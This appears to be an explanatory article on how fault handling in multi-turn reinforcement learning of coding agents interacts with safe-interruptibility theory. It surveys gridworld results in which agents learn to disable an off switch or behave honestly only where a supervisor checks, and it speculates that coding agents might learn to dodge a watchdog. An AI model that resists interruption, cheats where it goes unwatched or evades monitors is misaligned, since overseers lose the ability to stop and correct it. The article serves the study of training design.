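# Tool failures, sandbox timeouts and environment errors in multi-turn reinforcement learning of language-model agents

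## How agents are trained over many turns, and where faults enter

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first applied the method to language models that gave one answer to one prompt. They now also use it to train agents, language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the program it has to repair. An episode, which many papers call a rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the last action. A turn is one model output followed by one response from the environment, meaning the tools, files and machines that the agent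 acts on.

These tools and machines fail fairly often. Commands hang, sandboxes run out of memory, and connections drop. A fault is any such failure during an episode, whatever its cause. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a sample of early training episodes for its coding model, in which about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. Faults also affect evaluation. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, infrastructure errors made up roughly 27% of the original trials. Faults can hold back training considerably. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Their runs stalled at a score near 47 before they made the servers reliable. Comparable training recipes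 reached 73 to 74 afterwards, though the team could not say which part of the repair accounted for the gain.

Nobody can inspect the broken episodes one by one, so the training program needs a rule for handling them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox platform in which a single unit serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. The training program can leave the faulted episode out of the loss (masking), run the failed call or the whole episode again (retrying), or keep the episode with a reward, usually zero or a penalty (scoring). Each rule's effect on the agent depends on how training turns rewards into changes of behaviour.

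### One prompt, one answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out the standard description of this process as a Markov decision process, or MDP: a list of states, a list of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward. In the token-level MDP the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token on the end:

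$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

This transition is deterministic, since only one next state is possible once the model has chosen a token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives every token a reward of zero except the last, which receives the grader's score for the whole response.

One can also treat the entire answer as a single choice, because nothing outside the model can intervene between the first token and the last. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context, the complete response is the action, and one reward follows. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls it a degenerate MDP with a horizon of one step. The token-by-token and single-choice descriptions fit the same process, and earlier practice mixed them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers learned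 the reward as if for a bandit and then ran the optimisation token by token. All the randomness comes from the model's sampling. The grader may still crash, but there are no tool calls that could fail.

### Adding tools

When an agent uses tools, only part of the text comes from the model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a turn as two draws, first an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ and then an observation $o_{t+1}$ with probability $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$.

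Here $h_t$ is the history, which consists of the task and all actions and observations up to that point. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, and it assigns a probability to every possible action. The environment then returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, drawn from its dynamics $P$. The model controls the draw of the action but not the draw of the observation. If the action is "run the tests", $P$ may give most of the probability to an ordinary test report and a little to a message that the connection has dropped.

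The token-level MDP still applies after this change. While the model is writing an action, each token is still added to the text deterministically. When the action ends, the environment adds text that the model did not choose. *ArCHer* (2024) constructs a token-level MDP of this kind that spans several utterances and takes its rewards from the external environment.

The agent sees only part of what is going on, so Zhang and colleagues use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation of the state rather than the state itself. For example, free memory on the host machine is part of the state, but the agent may never learn of it. This matters for faults because a command with nothing to print and a sandbox that has stopped working can produce the same empty output.

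Tools are not always random. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) models the environment's transition function $P$ as deterministic, while *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on both deterministic and random environments. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a move always has the same effect, whereas moves in Frozen Lake have uncertain results. A shell command run twice on the same files usually prints the same thing, so faults may well cause a good share of the remaining randomness in coding tasks. A deterministic model cannot represent these faults unless its state includes the condition of the machines. A separate body of theory addresses whether a crash should count as part of $P$ or as an interruption from outside the task.

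### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $R(\tau)$ over the episodes $\tau$ that the current policy produces. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the update from the probability of an episode. With histories in place of their states, that probability is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(x) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

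where $\rho(x)$ is the chance of drawing task $x$. The derivation needs the gradient of this product, that is, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises it fastest. An identity helps: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for the task, one for each action and one for each observation. The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the action terms, so the gradients of all the others are zero. What remains is

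$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big]$$

The trainer samples episodes and makes every action in each episode more likely in proportion to that episode's reward. This is REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method. It needs no model of the environment, so it works with a compiler or a web browser, whose behaviour is too complex to model fully.

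$P$ no longer appears inside the brackets, but it still affects the expectation because the environment helps generate the episodes that the trainer averages over. Suppose an agent makes one decision: it looks an answer up with probability $p$ or answers from memory with probability $1-p$. The tool works with probability $q$. A successful lookup earns a reward of 1, a failed lookup earns 0, and memory is right half the time. The expected reward is $pq + 0.5(1-p)$, and its slope in $p$ is $q - 0.5$. If the tool works 90% of the time, the slope is +0.4 and training makes lookups more frequent. If it works 30% of the time, the slope is −0.2 and training makes them rarer. $q$ does not appear in the update rule, which contains only the logarithms of $p$ and $1-p$, multiplied by rewards, but it determines how many of the lookups earn a reward of 1. The agent therefore learns how reliable its tools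 are, provided that failed lookups stay in the data with a reward of 0.

### The baseline, and a group of four

Raw rewards give a noisy training signal. If every reward is 0 or 1, REINFORCE makes the actions in every successful episode more likely, even on a task so easy that success was expected. The remedy is to subtract a reference reward, called a baseline, from each reward. The difference is the advantage. Training makes an episode's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Shen and colleagues show that the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions, so a baseline that does not depend on the action changes the gradient's variance but not its expected value.

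Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind much of current agent training, takes its baseline from repeated attempts. The trainer runs the same task $n$ times, subtracts the group's mean reward $m$ from each reward $R_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - m}{\sigma}$$

If four attempts at a task receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the grader fails on the second attempt and returns 0 although the agent solved the task, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean falls to 0.25, and the advantages become about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The second attempt's advantage is now negative, so training discourages a correct solution. The other three advantages also change, although their rewards did not, because each advantage depends on the rewards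 of the whole group.

If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task at that step. Pu and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of $n$ attempts includes at least one success and one failure as $1 - s^n - (1-s)^n$, where $s$ is the success rate per attempt. For a hard task with $s = 0.05$, the chance is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with thirty-two. Nearly all of the gradient on such a task comes from the few successes, so a fault that spoils one of them can remove much of it.

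In its plain form, GRPO also gives every token of an episode the same advantage. If the sandbox fails in turn 40 and the trainer records a failure, a sensible edit in turn 3 is penalised too. Some developers prefer Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how an episode is going at each point. The KwaiKAT Team chose PPO partly because it can penalise a local mistake, such as a wrong tool call, without penalising the whole episode.

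### Why tool output stays out of the loss

An episode is one long text in which the agent's tokens alternate with tool output. The trainer must tell the two apart because the policy gradient sums only over the agent's actions. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write that observation tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". Pu and colleagues implement this by multiplying each token's term in the loss by 1 if the token came from the agent and 0 if it came from the environment. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, does the same.

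This mask implements the fact that $P$ drops out of the gradient. Without it, a successful episode would raise the probability that the model itself writes test reports and error messages, since those tokens would count as its actions. The masked text remains in the history and still affects what the agent does next. If a tool prints an error and the agent responds well, training makes that response more likely after that error, but does not train the model to produce the error text. Masking tool output is routine, but masking the agent's own tokens because a fault occurred discards evidence about what the agent did.

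### One coding episode

Pu and colleagues trained agents on software repositories, limiting each episode to 80 turns, two processors, 6 gigabytes of memory and 5,400 seconds in total. In a bug-fixing episode under these limits, the agent might read a bug report, search the code, edit a file, run the tests, edit again and submit. A harness, the program between the model and its tools, parses each of the model's outputs, executes the command and returns the result. At the end, a grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. Faults can enter this process at six places.

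| Fault | Does the agent see it? | Can the episode continue? | Who may have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | Usually, as an error message; some harnesses silently ask for the turn again | Yes | The agent, or the harness's parser |
| Error message from a tool | Yes | Yes | The agent's code or arguments, a gap in the set-up, or a failing machine |
| Hung command | Only if a time limit on the command returns control | Yes after a command limit; no once the episode's own limit runs out | An endless loop by the agent, or a slow disk or busy host |
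| Sandbox killed for memory | Yes if one process dies; no if the whole sandbox goes | Only if the sandbox survives or the system can restore it | A heavy job by the agent, or another episode on the same machine |
| Lost connection | No, or only as an empty or garbled response | Only if the system reconnects to an intact sandbox | The network or the scheduler, or an agent that stops its own session |
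| Grader timeout | No | The agent has finished; only the reward is missing | The grader's machine, or slow code in the agent's patch |

A malformed tool call is usually the agent's own mistake, but the parser can also cause one. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains models through unmodified agent harnesses, found that parsers that read a call while the model was still writing it sometimes truncated correctly written calls. The fix was to hold back the output and parse it once the turn was complete.

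Error messages from tools are a normal part of an episode, and an agent can learn from them as a programmer learns from a failing test. Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning at identical points in an episode. In ordinary states, the trained model chose the better next action in 46.8% of cases on a multi-turn coding task and 42.8% on Frozen Lake. Just after an injected wrong action, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, respectively. When both models continued the coding task from the same error states, the trained one succeeded in 38.5% of attempts and the untrained one in 22.9%. Recovery from errors seems to be a large part of what this training teaches, and discarding every episode that contains an error message would remove much of the material for learning it.

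A broken machine can produce the same kind of error message as a problem in the task. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) injected an out-of-memory error into a coding episode. The agent received it as an ordinary observation, took it for a memory problem in the task, changed its next action in response, and never found the actual bug.

A command may hang because the agent wrote an endless loop or because the machine is slow. The KwaiKAT Team traced many timeouts to disks about 95% full of sandbox images, where the clean-up process ran almost without pause. Timeouts spoiled 6 to 7% of all episodes, and better image management cut the share to below 1% without any change in the agent's behaviour. A timeout also does not always mean that the agent's work was bad. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that graders still score timed-out trials on whatever state the agent left, and 11.8% of these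 trials pass.

An agent's processor sits idle while the model generates its next action, so operators pack many sandboxes onto each machine, where they share memory. One machine on the platform of Huang and colleagues may host up to 3,200 containers. Pu and colleagues describe cases where the operating system kills one episode's worker although another episode on the same machine had taken the memory. When *Orchard* attributes a crash to exhausted resources, it retries with more memory and processor time, which makes sense if the original limit was too tight for the task.

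When a connection is lost, it may also be unclear whether the last command ran. Zhou and colleagues note that an interrupted action may have had no effect, its full effect or part of it, and that repeating it can corrupt the episode. For example, if a command that adds a line to a file runs twice, it adds two lines. Schedulers cause such breaks by design when they reassign processors from one training job to another. Huang and colleagues report that in an earlier version of DeepSeek's pipeline, this destroyed the program that drove the agent but left the sandbox running, so recovery required replaying a log of commands with their recorded results. The newer version runs that program outside the training job. Breaks can also go unnoticed. The KwaiKAT Team found that a single misalignment at a sandbox boundary could leave the next 40 or so observations empty while the agent kept working.

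The grader runs last, when the agent can no longer react to errors. A timeout at this stage is visible, but a misconfigured grader does more harm because it returns a reward that looks valid. In the same KwaiKAT audit, wrong environment variables corrupted the verdict on 6 to 7% of samples, in effect flipping their rewards.

An error message and a fault that ends the episode affect training differently. An error message is an observation, so it joins the history, the agent chooses another action, and the final reward reflects that choice. When a fault ends the episode, the agent can't act again, so training can only reinforce or discourage the actions taken before the fault.

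### External and agent-caused faults

An external fault is one whose probability does not depend on what the agent did, such as a network switch failing at random. An agent-caused fault is one that the agent's actions caused or made more likely, whether or not the agent intended it. Huang and colleagues saw an agent search every file from the root directory down, which is clumsy but ordinary, and reach a system file that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another agent ran the command "yes", which prints the same line forever, and the log filled tens of gigabytes of storage. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), the agent Claude Code ended its own session in 2 of 27 trials by running a command to stop all processes that matched a pattern, which its own process also matched. In the training program,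 such a fault may look much like a lost connection.

The symptom therefore does not identify the cause. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, labels every episode with the reason it ended, distinguishing completion from an exhausted budget, an overfull context and an execution failure. These labels are useful, but "execution failure" covers both random network faults and kernel crashes caused by the agent. Pu and colleagues go further and have the servers classify each fault as caused by the infrastructure or by the agent. They call this classification a heuristic and know of no way to make it exact, because an agent that runs arbitrary code can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can.

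Even when faults are random, an agent's behaviour affects how likely an episode is to contain one. The agent cannot change the risk of any single call, but it decides how many calls to make, so an agent that checks its work more often is exposed to more faults. Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5% into an existing training set-up, and about 9% of episodes had at least one. If faults occur independently at each step, that figure corresponds to episodes of about 19 steps. At 50 steps, the same rate would affect 22% of episodes.

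## Whether a fault is environment dynamics or an interruption

An agent trained on episodes with faults learns something about the faults, and the trainer has to decide whether it should. For example, an agent whose tool works only 30% of the time may learn to look up answers less often. That is sensible if the tool will be just as unreliable for users, but it is a bad habit if the failures came from an overloaded training cluster, which users will never encounter. An agent should learn the dynamics of its environment, but it should neither avoid nor seek interruptions, which are interventions from outside the task. This distinction comes from research on off switches, which began before language models were used as agents.

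### The robot that stayed indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, which is higher because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. Although the rewards were set correctly, the shutdowns changed the task and gave the robot a reason to stay indoors.

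Their remedy is to treat the rescue as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in the environment. With probability $w(h)$, which depends on the history $h$, an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ (such as "stop moving") takes over from the agent's own policy $\pi$. The behaviour that results is a mixture:

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = w(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1-w(h))\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

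Here $w$ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it, so it is part of the agent's program. It has to stay below 1 during learning, because an agent that always obeyed might never try some actions, but it may rise toward 1 as training goes on.

An agent is safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though no one would ever interrupt it again. More exactly, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, there must be a schedule for $w$ under which interruptions become as reliable as the rule specifies, while the agent's own policy still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies in the situations that the interrupted agent reaches. Their definition rules out both seeking and avoiding interruptions.

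Maximising reward does not produce this property. Theorem 8 proves this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value. In state 1, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, action $a$ gives 1 again, but an interruption forces action $b$, which gives 0. Without interruptions, the best policy is to always choose $a$, for a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Always choosing $b$ in state 1 gives $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

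Now suppose that interruptions strike at least half the time in state 2. An agent that keeps choosing $a$ earns 1 at once, at most 0.5 on average at the next step, and at most 1 at each step after that. This gives an upper limit of

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.25}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

and the true value is lower, since later interruptions cost something too. The best policy under interruptions is therefore to choose $b$ forever, for 1.8. That agent never enters state 2, so no one interrupts it again, and its clean record hides the 0.2 it has given up. Faults could plausibly have the same effect. If the fault rate falls during training, the machines may have become healthier, or the agent may have stopped doing the work that exposed it to faults.

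Whether this happens depends on the agent's learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. After every step, they move one entry toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning takes that value from the next state's highest entry, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes. In the example, Q-learning still values state 2 by action $a$, while Sarsa averages in the forced action $b$ and comes to prefer state 1.

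Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent still tries every action in every state often enough, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, which is to draw the next action used in the update from the agent's own uninterrupted policy. They also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include REINFORCE, can be fixed in a similar way.

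Interruptions can also affect an agent that nobody interrupts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car sometimes takes over and brakes, but does not dare to when the car behind is too close. The car behind learns to tailgate, because this prevents the braking that slows it down. The proposed solution requires agents to detect interruptions, so that interrupted observations can be removed from the training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining transitions have the same probabilities as they would without interruptions. A trainer who wants to treat faults this way also needs a reliable signal that an outside fault has occurred, and the symptom alone does not provide one.

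### The off switch and the whisky

An agent should learn to take some interventions into account and ignore others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests both cases in small grid environments. In the off-switch environment, the agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. On the way it must cross a cell that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode ends. It can take a detour to press a button that disables this interruption, but the designers want it to ignore the button. In the whisky environment, the goal is also worth 50 points, and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. An agent that drinks takes random actions 90% of the time from then on and struggles to reach the goal. The designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the flask.

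Leike and colleagues explained their predictions by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa learns the value of the behaviour it is following, including any interference. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn the best policy while following another one, so it ignores interference. The experiments matched these predictions. A2C, an on-policy method that uses policy gradients, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions but drank the whisky. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update avoided the whisky.

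Rainbow was indifferent only if, when the interruption replaced the agent's proposed move, the update used the move that the environment executed. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to record that move.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) turned this detail into a general model in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MDP) has the usual transition probabilities $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$ and adds an action-selection function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, $P_A$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. The two differ when there is an off switch, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

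Sarsa can be extended to this setting in two ways. Empirical Sarsa estimates the next state's value from the action the environment executes there, while Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt tested both, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, a method that tries many variants of a policy and moves toward those with the highest total reward. They simplified the whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the goal.

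| Algorithm | What the update relies on | Off-Switch | Whisky-Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Leaves the switch alone | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action from the agent's own policy | Leaves the switch alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually executed | Disables the switch | Avoids the whisky |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward of the episode | Disables the switch | Avoids the whisky |

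No algorithm behaved as intended in both environments. The results in the table also contradict the earlier explanation, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. Its runs on the off-switch task were somewhat unstable late in training, probably because of a fixed learning rate. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's behaviour depends on the quantity it optimises. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the unmodified MDP, while the evolution strategy maximises the reward the agent actually collects, including the effects of modifications.

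An algorithm can behave correctly in both environments only if the designer chooses which interventions count as action modifications and which as state transitions. If the training program records the move the drunken agent chose instead of the random one it made, the randomness becomes part of the environment's dynamics, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Q-learning still ignores the interruption at the off switch if the program records the executed move there. This relabelling works only when the modification depends solely on the policy's action probabilities in the current state.

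In a further experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward for one extra point. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy and, if it cheats in the simulation, forces it to abort with a penalty of 3 points. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cheated in both places, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where the supervisor doesn't intervene. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. An agent can thus avoid an intervention by moving to situations where it is rarer, or by changing whatever triggers it. A coding agent might similarly run fewer tests, or learn which commands set off a watchdog program.

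### What kind of event a killed sandbox is

Suppose a coding agent runs the full test suite and the operating system kills the sandbox for using too much memory. The harness executed the agent's command as written, and only the response was unusual. Zhou and colleagues describe the condition of an episode after each completed action as the logged text, the sandbox's files and its running processes. A kill destroys the processes and perhaps the files but leaves the text intact. In the terms of Langlois and Everitt, the kill is formally a state transition, because $P_A$ left the agent's action unchanged and $P_S$ produced a rare next state.

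Some faults modify the agent's actions. When a parser truncates a correctly written tool call, as happened in ClawGym II, the harness executes something the agent did not choose. Most faults that end episodes do not modify actions.

A killed sandbox is an interruption only if the trainer treats it as one. The same is true of the warehouse robot: carrying it indoors is as much an event in the world as a crash is, but Orseau and Armstrong described it as a change in the robot's behaviour. One could similarly describe a killed sandbox as the operating system forcing a "stop" action on the agent, but the description changes nothing unless the learning algorithm uses it. Q-learning could disregard interruptions because it had an estimate of what the best action would have earned, whereas GRPO has no such estimate for a killed episode.

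For timeouts, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to supply one. They train a value function $\hat v(s)$, which estimates the future reward from state $s$, and use a different target for its updates depending on why the episode stopped:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

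When something outside the environment stops an episode, Pardo and colleagues recommend crediting the agent with the estimated value of the state it had reached. If a coding agent runs out of time in a state that leads to success 70% of the time, the trainer credits it with about 0.7 instead of 0. For a killed sandbox, the estimate would have to use the state just before the kill, since the state after it is worthless. PPO's critic could provide the estimate, although an agent might learn to stop where the critic is too optimistic. GRPO has no critic, so the trainer has to rerun the episode or discard it, and discarding it is likely to introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote.

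### From gridworlds to language models

Language-model agents may respond to faults as these small agents responded to interruptions, but this is an inference. The gridworlds have at most a hundred cells, and the agents met the same interruption on about half of their passes through one cell. A coding agent works on thousands of different tasks, and faults may affect only a few percent of its episodes.

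The best argument for the inference is that the derivation of the policy gradient holds for any environment dynamics, as long as the agent's actions come from its own policy. They still do when a sandbox is killed. If the trainer keeps the killed episodes with a reward of 0, the average update therefore raises expected reward in an environment where sandboxes get killed, and avoiding kills is one way to raise it. The experiments also support the inference. A2C, which uses policy gradients, pressed the button. The evolution strategy did too, using only total episode rewards, and plain GRPO also receives only those.

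Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE in a case where the derivation does not apply, because the executed actions did not come from the agent's policy. The agent chose between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the action-selection function inverted its preferences, so the environment mostly executed options that the policy gave a low probability. The evolution strategy adapted by favouring the worst option and received an average reward of 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability between the two better options and received −0.54. Its outcome differed from that of every other algorithm, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work. The result is a reason for caution about truncated tool calls more than about killed sandboxes.

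There is therefore fairly good evidence for the direction of the effect on language models, but its size is unknown. A rare fault changes the average update only slightly, and the noise from ordinary successes and failures may outweigh that change for much of a training run.

### Three criteria and three faults

The mathematics doesn't determine how to classify a fault, so the designer has to decide whether the agent should learn to prevent it. It helps to know whether the fault also happens in deployment, when users run the agent, and whether its probability depends on what the agent does. Deployment matters because, as Langlois and Everitt argue, an agent should not learn to rely on a supervisor who steps in only during training. The agent's influence matters because an agent can do little about a random fault except expose itself to it less.

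A fault is normally worth learning about if users will meet it and the agent can influence it, but not if it is random and confined to the training cluster. Some faults meet only one of the first two conditions. On DeepSeek's platform, for example, an agent's file search triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, but users would probably never encounter that bug. Learning to avoid it would be useless, and treating the crash as an interruption could let the agent escape a bad score by crashing the machine, so it is better to fix the bug.

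| | Memory kill | Network outage | Hung test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it happen in deployment? | Yes, but often at a different limit | Yes for web tools; the link to a training sandbox is particular to the cluster | Yes, though a user may be willing to wait |
| Does its probability depend on the agent? | Often, but not if another episode took the memory | Not for a single call, but more calls bring more exposure | Often, but not if a slow disk is to blame |
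| Should the agent learn to prevent it? | Yes, by using less memory; not by skipping tests | No, but it should learn to cope with one | Yes, by avoiding endless loops and limiting slow commands |

The case for treating a memory kill as dynamics is that every computer has finite memory and the agent decides how much to use. For example, the agent can run the tests one file at a time or start sixteen processes at once. An agent that never experienced the consequences of running out of memory during training might crash its users' machines.

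The limit may be arbitrary, which is a reason to treat hitting it as an interruption. Operators choose it partly to fit more sandboxes onto each machine, and the choice affects results. In internal experiments reported in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by up to 6 percentage points between the most and the least generous set-ups. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processor capacity, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. A trainer could set limits the same way, so that the remaining kills would more often reflect wasteful behaviour by the agent.

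A kill is more clearly an interruption when a neighbouring episode used up the machine's memory. Giving the killed episode zero reward discourages actions that did no harm, while the episode that used the memory continues and may earn full reward. A memory kill is best treated as environment dynamics when the sandbox exceeds its own realistic limit, and as an interruption when the machine runs out of memory for other reasons.

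The argument for treating a fault as an interruption is stronger when the fault is a network outage, because the agent can lower its exposure only by making fewer calls. If each outage ends the episode with a reward of 0, the agent has an incentive to check its work less, which does not help users whose connections work.

The argument for treating a fault as dynamics is that users' connections fail too, and an agent that sees a failed download can try again, look for a local copy or tell the user. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes both removing faults and training on them. The KwaiKAT Team's repairs cut the rate of faulty sandbox feedback to below 2%, and training collapses became roughly ten times rarer. The team also added brief command failures, truncated outputs and missing dependencies to its training data, so that the model would learn to keep diagnosing the problem instead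 of stopping at the first sign of failure. These policies are compatible because an agent can respond to a command that visibly fails, and its final reward can reflect how well it did so, whereas it can learn nothing useful from a grader that returns the wrong result. For an outage, this suggests that the error message should count as dynamics and the loss of the whole episode as an interruption.

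Planned outages fit neither category well. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that someone interrupts every night at 2 a.m. The agent should not resist the interruption, but it should arrange its work so that this does little damage. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution. A coding agent that knows about upcoming maintenance could save its changes first.

Whether a hung test suite counts as environment dynamics or an interruption depends most on what the time limit is for. If the deployed agent will also have a time limit, Pardo and colleagues hold that the limit is part of the environment and that the agent must be able to tell how much time remains. In their example game, the agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 point but then loses 1 point per step. The best strategy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent without a clock cannot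 learn this and does best by never jumping. In simulated robot-control tasks, PPO also performed significantly better when its input included the remaining time. Similarly, timeouts look like random failures to a coding agent that cannot see its time limits. If it can see the limits, it may learn to run only the relevant tests or to set a shorter limit on a risky command.

If the limit exists only to keep training moving, the timeout is an interruption. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in 200-step episodes, using the value estimate at each timeout to account for future rewards, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead treated the time limit as part of the task and gave the robot the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over. This gains distance before the limit but is useless for a robot that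 has to keep going. A coding agent could similarly learn to submit a half-tested patch just before a limit that its users do not impose.

Even when the time limit is realistic, the agent should learn from timeouts caused by its own endless loops but not from those caused by slow disks. The trainer can tell the two apart only if it has a record of what caused each timeout. The recipe for the language model GLM-5 uses recorded causes to sort its failed episodes.

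## Armstrong's deleted episodes, and what masking, retrying and scoring reward

When an agent's choices affect which episodes get deleted, deleting the ones spoiled by a fault can still reward or punish the agent, even though those episodes are left out of the loss. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave a small example in which deleting the interrupted episodes makes the agent head toward the interruption, the opposite of what a safely interruptible agent should do.

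### Why deletion misleads

The agent starts in state $s_0$ and chooses between two actions. Action $a$ is worth $\gamma/3$ and action $b$ is worth $\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so the agent should choose $b$. Action $a$ leads to state $s_1$, from which the agent moves at random to $s_3$ or $s_4$, whatever it does. Action $a$ has a value of $\gamma/3$ if, for instance, $s_3$ and $s_4$ are equally likely and the move to $s_4$ gives a reward of 2/3 while the move to $s_3$ gives none.

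Now suppose that someone interrupts the agent every time it enters $s_3$, and the trainer deletes the whole episode. In the remaining data, $s_1$ always leads to $s_4$. The estimated value of $s_1$ doubles to 2/3, and action $a$ appears to be worth $2\gamma/3$, which is more than $b$ is worth. The agent switches to $a$ and enters $s_3$ more often. Collecting more data does not help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

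The deletion need not be complete. With the same probabilities and rewards, if the trainer deletes a share $w$ of the episodes that enter $s_3$, action $a$ appears to be worth

$$\frac{2\gamma}{3(2-w)}$$

This is greater than $\gamma/2$ once $w$ exceeds two thirds.

Deletion changed no rewards in this example. It removed the bad outcomes of $a$ and kept the good ones, while $b$ lost no episodes. If the trainer had deleted a third of all episodes at random, both averages would have stayed the same. The bias arises because the chance of deletion depends on the action.

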